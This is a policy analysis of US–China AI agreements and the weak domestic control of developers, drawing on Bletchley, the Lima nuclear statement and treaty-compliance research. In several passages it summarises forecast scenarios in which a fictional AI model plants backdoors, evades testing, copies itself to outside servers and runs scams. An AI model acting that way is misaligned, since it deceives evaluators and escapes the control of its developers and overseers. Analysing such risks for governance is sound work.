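# US–China agreement on AI principles under weak domestic control of AI developers

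## A scenario in which governments agree but cannot bind developers

Companies in the United States and China train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 the two governments have begun to agree on some of what AI should and should not do. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Most of these are agreements on principles, which state what should or should not happen but carry no legal duty, inspection or penalty.

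Developers, rather than governments, train most AI models. They include companies and laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. An agreement between the two countries' presidents affects a model only if someone at one of these firms acts differently. Whether that happens depends largely on domestic control, which is a government's ability to learn what developers in its territory do, to order them to change it, and to enforce the order. In this scenario, Washington and Beijing agree on principles, perhaps sincerely, but neither can make its developers act on them, let alone the many people who run models they have downloaded.

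### The two dimensions

Relations between the great powers range from open rivalry to cooperation, and domestic control ranges from governments that can do little more than ask to governments that license or own their developers. Combining the two gives three scenarios besides the one just described. If the powers agree and also control their developers, they can carry out a promise through licences, inspections or even a joint halt to development. If they are rivals with strong control, each government directs its developers to work for the state, as in the "US National Project" that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes. If they are rivals with weak control, companies race one another for their own reasons and governments mostly do not intervene.

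The tools for coordinating AI policy between the United States and China mostly differ from those for regulating developers at home, so an agreement between the two governments does not by itself show that laboratories will comply. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, rates twenty mechanisms separately for domestic regulation and for coordination between states. Seven count as primary levers for domestic regulation, five count as primary levers for coordination between states, and only one counts as both. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the suspicion that reassuring a rival government and changing a company's behaviour usually require different mechanisms.

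Earlier forecasters tended to focus on one dimension and assume the other would follow from it. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the research organisation RAND, sorted possible futures by who would control AI development. In one, American companies lead and the US government does not meaningfully regulate them. In another, the US government seizes control, and other states may start their own programmes for fear of falling behind. In a third, a consortium of governments and firms from around the world controls development.

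*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for developing domestic practices first, because the openings for international cooperation may be narrow and the United States is most likely to use one if it already has domestic practices that work. In this scenario, the opening comes before such practices are in place. The two governments may also be weak in different ways or to different degrees. One might have sweeping powers that it seldom uses on AI developers, while the other might have hardly any powers to use.

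### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind in question consists mainly of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer produces them by training the model, which means running software that processes huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The term is awkward to use in a rule because it refers to different models each year.

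Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which specialists often count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs use around 10²⁷ operations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with well over 10²⁷ operations as more than 100 times the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Regulators like to use compute as a measure of a model's ability because it leaves physical traces, such as chips, buildings and electricity bills. But the measure is imperfect, because developers can compress a large model into a much smaller one that keeps most of its ability.

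After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a software interface. It can then watch for misuse, fix faults and cut people off. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. People who do so without having trained the model are called downstream users. They can fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on material they choose, and this can remove the developer's safeguards. The UK Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), therefore expects open-weight systems to be easier for bad actors to abuse and harder for authorities to monitor and control. It also counts China as the leader in open-weight systems since early 2025.

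### Five links between a promise and a developer

International lawyers faced this general problem long before it arose with AI. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, contrast two sorts of treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, so even the poorest state could comply simply by not conducting such tests. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent is also a promise made by states, but the emissions come from power stations and cars. To comply, a state must therefore pass a law or decree, write detailed regulations, and enforce them effectively.

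A promise about how AI companies release their products belongs with the sulphur. For AI, the intermediate steps come down to five links:

1. A clear commitment: the governments have agreed on something definite enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer is acting in line with it.
2. Legal authority at home: some law allows each government to impose that conduct on a developer.
3. Knowledge of what developers do: officials find out about the relevant conduct, and find out in time.
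4. Power to compel: when officials give an order, the developer obeys, or suffers enough for disobeying that others will.
5. Reach over models already released: the government can still do something about weights that are on other people's machines.

Suppose the US and Chinese presidents jointly pledge that no dangerous AI model will be released without testing. The pledge would be uncontroversial, but further steps would be needed to carry it out.

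Almost every term in the pledge needs defining before it is a clear commitment. "Dangerous" could mean trained with more than some quantity of compute, able to help with a biological weapon, or whatever the developer's own staff consider dangerous. "Release" plainly covers publishing the weights and probably covers selling access, but perhaps not letting a thousand employees use the model inside the company. "Testing" might mean six weeks with a government institute or an afternoon of checks by the developer's own staff. Negotiators often know this. Chayes and Chayes observe that when negotiators cannot settle an issue, they sometimes choose wording that each side can interpret as it likes. Vagueness can also be sensible if there isn't enough political support for anything more precise. Precision has drawbacks too, since a developer can stop just short of a threshold such as 10²⁷ operations.

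Even a fairly precise rule leaves room for each government to judge its own compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences while staying within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to review each planned test against intricate internal rules. By Chayes and Chayes' account, the unit applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and Washington would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Two governments that each certified their own companies' models by confidential methods would face much the same problem.

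Even if the pledge is well worded, a president's promise to another president does not bind companies. The government needs legal authority to enforce it, from either a new statute or an existing one that is broad enough. Without that authority, the government can only ask companies to comply, which sometimes works. In a fictional scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a company called FrontierAI voluntarily gives its newest model to the US government's testing centre, and its chief executive agrees to delay the release when the testers want more time. The arrangement depends on the chief executive's consent, which a successor might not give, even though it looks like government control from outside. A law can also exist but have little effect. Chayes and Chayes allow that a state may be "in compliance" once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps, even if, for example, factories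 pollute as much as before.

Officials also need to know that a model exists, that its developer is about to release it, and roughly what it can do. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show what software is running inside. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* treats this as a basic barrier to checking any AI agreement, because a harmless language model and a system with military uses may look the same from outside. Officials therefore depend on developers reporting honestly, on employees speaking up, or on inspectors with the right to enter and the skill to understand what they find. Inspectors may also come too late because the developer itself doesn't know what its model can do. In the story, FrontierAI's model passes government evaluation and goes on sale months after secretly planting backdoors in the company's own systems. This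 would have satisfied the pledge to the letter, because the model was tested before release, even though the testing missed the sabotage.

Governments also need the power to compel developers. Suppose officials know that a company plans to release an untested model on Friday. To stop it, they need an order that takes effect by Thursday and a penalty larger than the release is worth to the company. The company may treat a fine that arrives two years later, after appeals, as a business expense. Good laws and good intentions do not guarantee that a government can control its companies. Inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among other countries. Chayes and Chayes single out this example because those two countries should have been about as willing and able as any to control such exports.

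The last difficulty is that governments cannot recall model weights once they are released. Suppose a developer tests an open-weight model, finds it safe with the safeguards in place, and publishes it. A downstream user in a third country then strips out the safeguards and posts the altered version. That user, not the developer, has released a dangerous model without testing it, and is probably beyond the reach of either president. A government can have the original file taken down from a website, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Officials can correct a mistake about a closed model days later, but they must use whatever control they have over an open one before its release.

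A pledge fails if any one of these links fails, however strong the others are. If each link had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. The chances are not really independent, since a government that cares enough to pass a statute will probably also pay for inspectors. But the arithmetic roughly shows why a sincere promise with reasonable arrangements behind it might still fail.

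A developer may also test its models for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as customers' expectations or its staff's fear of what they are building. Its conduct then matches the pledge even though the pledge didn't cause it, so anyone judging whether an agreement worked has to ask what the developer would have done without it.

### Will and capacity

Chayes and Chayes argue that when a government signs an agreement and its companies carry on as before, the cause is usually not bad faith. States do sometimes sign with no intention of complying, as some have with human rights treaties, but Chayes and Chayes think wilful violation is infrequent. They offer three more ordinary explanations. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the state may be unable to do what it promised, or the change may take time, so that a slow success looks like a failure if judged after two years.

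Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the member states had fully met the requirement to report their yearly consumption of the main chemicals. Reporting is about the least demanding obligation a treaty can impose. Most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, and most lacked the capacity to report without technical help.

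Neither the United States nor China is short of money or engineers, but the engineers who understand frontier models mostly work for the developers. Pavel and colleagues listed government's inability to match private salaries among the reasons it lags behind the companies it might want to regulate. Time is also a problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that domestic regulation of nuclear power developed piece by piece over seventy years. A frontier model is out of date in one or two years. A rich state can therefore lack the capacity to regulate, though it will find it harder than a poor state to argue that nobody is at fault.

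If a government wants to bind its developers but cannot, then money, expertise, shared testing methods and patience may help, and threats from abroad probably will not. Technical help will not solve the problem if the government could bind them but prefers not to, because it wants them to win a race or because they are politically powerful. A foreign partner may struggle to tell which case it faces, since an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it is unable. One useful sign is how well the government controls the same companies on matters it cares about. If it can stop a firm from selling a chip or publishing political satire, it is harder to believe that it cannot require a safety test.

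In some cases, one branch of government will lack the capacity to bind developers and another will lack the will. For example, a president may want a testing law that the legislature refuses to pass. Describing each branch's position is more accurate than asking which of them is "the government".

There are two reasons for caution about the whole approach. First, Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can establish empirically how often states comply with treaties in general. They assume a general tendency to comply because the assumption is useful for improving compliance in practice. Second, high compliance may only show that states promise what they were going to do anyway. Compliance can also fail to solve the problem. One of their footnotes describes how members of the international whaling convention fully respected their quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas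 were too high. Vague AI principles are open to the last two objections, since a government can honour them completely while nothing changes.

Weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations, only a promise to cooperate on research, information and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely. An agreement on AI principles might develop in the same way. But scientists had meanwhile come to agree on the cause of the ozone damage, and it would be rash to count on a similar consensus about AI.

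### How forecasters have written such a world

Two recent sets of scenarios come close to this one. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published the first set in July 2025. It has five storylines with two endings each, and the relevant storyline is "Diplomacy".

It turns on an accident. In September 2027 FrontierAI launches Nova, a personal AI agent, with conditional approval from the government's testing centre. A user presses Nova to make fast money trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of the backdoors it had planted earlier, copies itself to rented servers in several countries, and starts running scams. The rogue copies make about $140,000 before FrontierAI, the US military's cyber command and the large cloud companies shut them down. The damage is small and the fright is enormous. The US president calls on companies to pause deployment,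 a summit meets in Washington in 2028, and a hotline links the American and Chinese leaders. (The real governments agreed on their incident channel well ahead of this schedule.)

In February 2029 another invented company, EthosAI, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to sell. It urges both governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including those that companies use only internally. The two leaders reject a ban that broad and agree on a compromise over the hotline. Companies can continue development internally, but neither country lets its companies publicly release more capable models. Both countries also tighten data-centre security and ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Each government privately knows that the deal leaves the other's military AI untouched.

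The story then splits into two branches. In "Licensed Utopia" researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and a treaty follows with licences, audits, on-site inspections and a 25 per cent tax on licensed companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, expands to enforce it. In "Unstable Pause" the safety research falls behind. Diplomats discuss chips with built-in monitors, but nobody can be sure that a determined state would not remove or bypass the monitors, or secretly make chips without them. Even with auditors from each country in the other's chip factories, evasion and bribery remain plausible. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive persuades a new US president to allow a twelve-month "controlled pilot" of its latest system, and Beijing does the same within days.

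Concerns about enforcement recur throughout "Diplomacy", but they are nearly always about whether the other state will comply. Özcan and colleagues have companies obey as soon as the leaders reach a deal. No legislature votes, no company sues, and nobody publishes weights in defiance. The pause breaks down because the governments change their minds, with a developer's encouragement, rather than because they are unable to enforce it. "Diplomacy" therefore combines agreement with fairly strong control over companies, at least over what they release.

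The study depicts agreement between governments and weak control of developers in separate storylines. Weak control appears in "Decentralised Mayhem", where a company called OmniAI publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards designed to survive tampering. A research collective breaks the safeguards by December 2027, uncensored copies spread, and a wave of automated hacking follows that nobody can stop. Officials and companies try to coordinate, but enforcement is inconsistent. The United States, the European Union and China hurriedly pass matching bans on publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only after the copies are out. Meanwhile, relations between the powers worsen, and the leading blocs tend to ignore attacks on their rivals.

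The Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June 2026 to help British officials test their policies against possible worlds of 2030. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including global cooperation. For global cooperation, a score of 1 means that rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict, while a 5 means that nations agree on shared standards for governing AI, although strategic competition and military uses continue. Domestic control is not one of the six uncertainties, so the last column below draws on the scenario narratives.

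| Scenario for 2030 | Global cooperation | Government control over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Trade controls on key AI inputs; little about developers themselves |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Western rules carry little weight over leading Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Washington steers the leading US firms without owning them |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Washington steers the leading US firms without owning them |
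| Take-Off | 1 | US firms merged into a public-private partnership; China's AI sector nationalised |

"Augmented Growth" is the nearest match. The text gives it the top score for cooperation, although the description of its chart puts the figure at about 4. Its safety standards are shared among allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Other countries comply only partially, and suspicion is growing that certain nations are subverting the measures. The scenario therefore includes a gap between commitments and compliance, but it has no agreement between the United States and China, and the suspicion falls on states rather than on companies that their governments cannot control. "Open Frontier" includes downloaded models that cannot be controlled, in a world split into American and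 Chinese spheres.

Neither study contains the exact combination of US–China agreement and weak control over developers, but this does not imply that the combination is unlikely. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five storylines by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, so neither study was designed to vary domestic control separately from relations between states.

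## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), the meeting lasted 90 minutes, and much of it covered the familiar topics of Taiwan, export controls and North Korean troops in Russia. They also agreed on one new sentence about nuclear weapons.

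Biden and Xi signed no joint text, so the agreement exists only in the summaries, or readouts, that each government published after the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A separate sentence in the readout states that they stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently.

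China published two accounts. In the first, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" rather than "affirmed" the need for human control. The rest of that sentence is the same, but the account omits the sentence on military AI and a phrase about addressing the risks of AI systems. Less than four hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both and uses "affirmed". The American and Chinese accounts therefore differ very little.

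The pledge on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI in any of the three texts, but it appears in their paragraphs on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine.

### How China came to agree

American officials had been working towards such a statement for years. In 2021 a US commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according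 to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*.

At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, between officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department and a Chinese delegation that included the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator. The American side reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, in the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, includes a protest against US restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides called the talks constructive, but neither reported a specific agreement or mentioned nuclear weapons.

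In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. When China accepted the Lima sentence two months later, a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed. According to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he would not speak for Beijing and replied only that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did.

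The narrower wording of the Lima sentence may be part of why the two governments could agree on it. The 2022 and Seoul texts cover the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons and those that carry it out. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so a government that accepts it commits to much less.

### What "human control" covers

In a nuclear force, satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, analysts and software interpret the signals, communications networks carry warnings up and orders down, and crews launch the weapons. Specialists call the parts that handle information and communications "nuclear command, control and communications", or NC3. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes the use of AI within NC3 from the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence addresses only that decision.

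A government could keep its promise of human control and still start a nuclear war because of a software error. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and wrongly reports that two hundred missiles are on their way, and the president believes the report and orders a counterattack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns of false alarms of this kind. However, governments would be reluctant to exclude AI from early warning altogether. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, found that all five saw value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions.

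Advice is a harder case because nothing has to malfunction. Suppose a leader has six minutes to respond to a real attack and picks one of three options from an AI system, each with an estimate of the lives it would save. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that such menus may leave out more creative responses, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. The leader could refuse all three, but has little time to think of a fourth and perhaps no independent information to base it on. The Lima wording does not require a minimum time for deliberation or a second source of information.

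A third difficulty concerns what happens after a leader orders a strike. Suppose the target is a naval base, and software chooses the missiles, plans their routes and finds the ships again if they leave port. The leader controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons but perhaps not what they hit. The 2022 promise would apply here because it covers "executing" decisions, but the Lima sentence probably does not. A standing order is even harder to classify. If a leader instructs a machine in peacetime to retaliate if the capital is destroyed, one can say that a human made the decision months earlier or that the machine made it on the day of the attack.

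Even specialists sometimes describe the statement as broader than it is. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the presidents did not mention execution. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by "human control", "meaningful human control" or a "human in the loop". The US Defense Department defines a human as in the loop if the weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets, and as "on the loop" if a person can intervene but the weapon can proceed without one. A president who approved a machine's suggestion after ten seconds would still count as in the loop under this definition.

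American and Chinese experts have tried to reduce the confusion through unofficial talks, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the two teams decided to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each could see exactly what the other meant.

### Promising one's own conduct

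Despite these gaps, the Lima promise is far easier to carry out than a promise about commercial AI. A government can break a promise about its own conduct by changing its mind or by losing track of what its forces do. If the promise is about companies' conduct, the government can also fail despite its best efforts, because the companies may not obey. In Chayes and Chayes' terms, Lima resembles the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests more than the treaty on sulphur emissions.

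Of the five links between a promise and a change in conduct, only the clear commitment is seriously in doubt, and only in borderline cases. No reasonable reading of the sentence would let software launch a missile entirely on its own. Legal authority is hardly a problem, since Biden and Xi could each order a nuclear strike when they made the promise. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has that authority, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains, and Xi is the chairman. Both governments can compel the officers who run their nuclear forces, and neither has released its launch software to the public.

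Each government's knowledge of the AI in nuclear forces is less certain. A president can demand a list of every AI system in the country's own nuclear forces and expect to receive one, though whoever compiles it may not understand how each system behaves under pressure. Neither president can demand such a list from the other, so each side has to take the other's compliance largely on trust, even though it can probably ensure its own.

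Private companies still matter here because they supply software that informs decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (2026) covers the Pentagon's contracts with companies that build language models and its dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over safeguards. If a warning centre used a commercial model to summarise intelligence reports, the company that trained the model would understand it better than the officers did and might change its behaviour in an update. A general could forbid the use of the model to launch weapons but could not make its summaries accurate by giving an order.

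The armed forces can test a product, write conditions into the contract or decline to buy it, which gives them a remedy that a regulator lacks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also identifies an advantage in the technology's commercial origins, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public and diplomats can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. But a promise that covered everything informing a nuclear decision, as the 2022 text does, would depend on developers. The Lima promise leaves out early warning and advice, and this narrow wording also keeps it within the two governments' control.

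### A promise that requires little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, offer a less flattering reason why governments keep promises like this one. They were replying to Chayes and Chayes, among others, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties and inferred that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues agree that states mostly comply, but they argue that this doesn't show punishment matters little, because states choose which treaties to sign.

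They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music.

Their equivalent of musical difficulty is "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. The other country can respond by abandoning its own cuts for a while, and the agreement holds only if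 the cheater loses at least as much from this as it gained by cheating. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Much of the history of arms control fits this argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and Downs and colleagues report that it had the worst compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit, at close to 36,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced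 size by a fifth. Downs and colleagues are unimpressed even by the Montreal Protocol, because most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified it.

The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are counterexamples. They removed whole classes of missile and cut others deeply, yet had no provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is a fair point, but it applies to any estimate of depth, including low ones.

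The Lima promise looks very shallow by this measure. Sullivan told reporters at the White House briefing that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. AI Frontiers points out that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to give up consequential decisions. Both governments had favoured human oversight before they met. Perry World House says governments have found the scenario of AI making a launch decision "relatively easy to disavow". Leaders have little to gain from breaking the promise, so it holds without any threat of punishment, and compliance is almost no evidence of whether the two countries would keep a harder one.

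In 2024 the promise apparently didn't forbid anything either government wanted to do. That could change even if the wording stays the same. If missiles become faster and a first strike becomes more likely to kill the leadership, a government may start to want a system that can retaliate without waiting for a human, which the promise would forbid.

### After Lima

No public evidence shows that either country removed, redesigned or cancelled a system because of the Lima statement. Secrecy would hide most such changes, so its absence is only weak evidence that none took place. Both countries' public policies, which are easier to follow, have mostly confirmed the principle.

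In December 2024 the US Congress adopted a statement of policy in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes beyond the Lima statement by covering execution, but it carries no penalty, and the same section supports using AI to strengthen early warning networks. The Arms Control Association reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. That wording closely follows the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy, so the United States would quite possibly hold the same position if the Lima meeting had never happened.

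A stricter law may follow. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft leaves out one senator's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses of its AI and autonomous systems, and its operational testing office to check that they work as expected. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so a government can lack the capacity to regulate even itself. By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027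 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

China returned to the subject in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, calling it essential that humans take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". This wording is broader and vaguer than the Lima sentence. The white paper came out a year after Biden's meeting with Xi, when the United States had a different president, which suggests that China's position was not merely a courtesy to Biden.

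Supporters of the Lima statement would say that it shouldn't be judged by whether it led to cancelled weapons. Sullivan argued that "you need to start somewhere", and that the long-term danger lay in two nuclear powers being unable to agree on basically anything in this area. A public promise gives later negotiators wording that neither side can easily disown. It may also reassure military planners slightly about the other side's intentions, though they would be unwise to rely on a promise they cannot check. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment beforehand, called it a "valuable first step".

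The claim about a reference point has held up best. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that built on the Lima principle (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). The experts were concerned with incidents well beyond the wording of the 2024 sentence, such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network and leaving leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

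Official talks came more slowly. In Lima, Sullivan acknowledged that he had no assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward. When Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the think tank CNAS (2026) reported the following May that no further discussions had taken place. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers were still holding no active talks on how to put human control into practice. The United States and China reached an understanding on military AI that November, two years after Lima and under a different American president, so the 2024 statement deserves at most a small part of the credit.

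## China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration

A year before Lima, the United States and China had agreed on a broader text that, unlike the Lima agreement, concerned companies. On 1 November 2023, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration that day. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary.

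### What the declaration asks of developers

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) deals mainly with the most capable general-purpose models, described there as "frontier AI". The signatories worry that people may misuse these models and that developers may fail to keep them under control. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accept that the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

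The declaration says little about developers. It gives companies that build frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluation. The signatories also "encourage" everyone concerned to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. A company could arguably meet this request with a two-page plan, and it would break no rule by publishing nothing. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit their models for safety testing. This overstates the commitment, because the declaration never says that anyone outside the company should do the testing.

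The governments promise little more about their own conduct. They resolve to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, which may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" soften five of their statements. The declaration sets up no inspections or penalties, and the only date it gives is 2024, when the governments hope to meet again.

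The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), issued the next day, does not list China among its participants. In it, ten countries and the European Union accepted a role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. The companies taking part included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and none was Chinese. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. This commitment was also voluntary, but an outsider could at least find out whether a company had handed over a model.

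It isn't clear whether China refused to join the testing plan or never had a real chance to. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did* (2023) reports that, according to the Chinese science ministry, Wu attended on the second day. Britain had not listed China among the participants, however, and Wu does not appear in the group photograph. The ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the plan. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of "like-minded countries". Wu apparently did not oppose testing itself, since his speech on the first day called for a testing and assessment system, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

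### Which later texts each country signed

For the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the hosts again kept China out of the leaders' session and invited it only to the ministers' meeting. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three Seoul texts. The leaders' texts mostly concern cooperation among AI safety institutes, the new public bodies that test models. The ministers' text is more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. It lists two capabilities that could pose severe risks, which are meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals before the next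 summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the two countries reversed positions. China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement (RTHK, 2025), while the United States and Britain did not. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed the summit's declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and international organisations.

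| Summit text | United States | China | What it says about developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Strong responsibility for safety; encouragement to be transparent |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Yes | No | Outside testing before and after release |
| Seoul leaders' texts, 2024 | Yes | No | Particular responsibility; mention of the companies' own commitments |
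| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Thresholds for severe risk, to be worked out with companies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Yes | General principles, such as AI that is open, ethical and safe |
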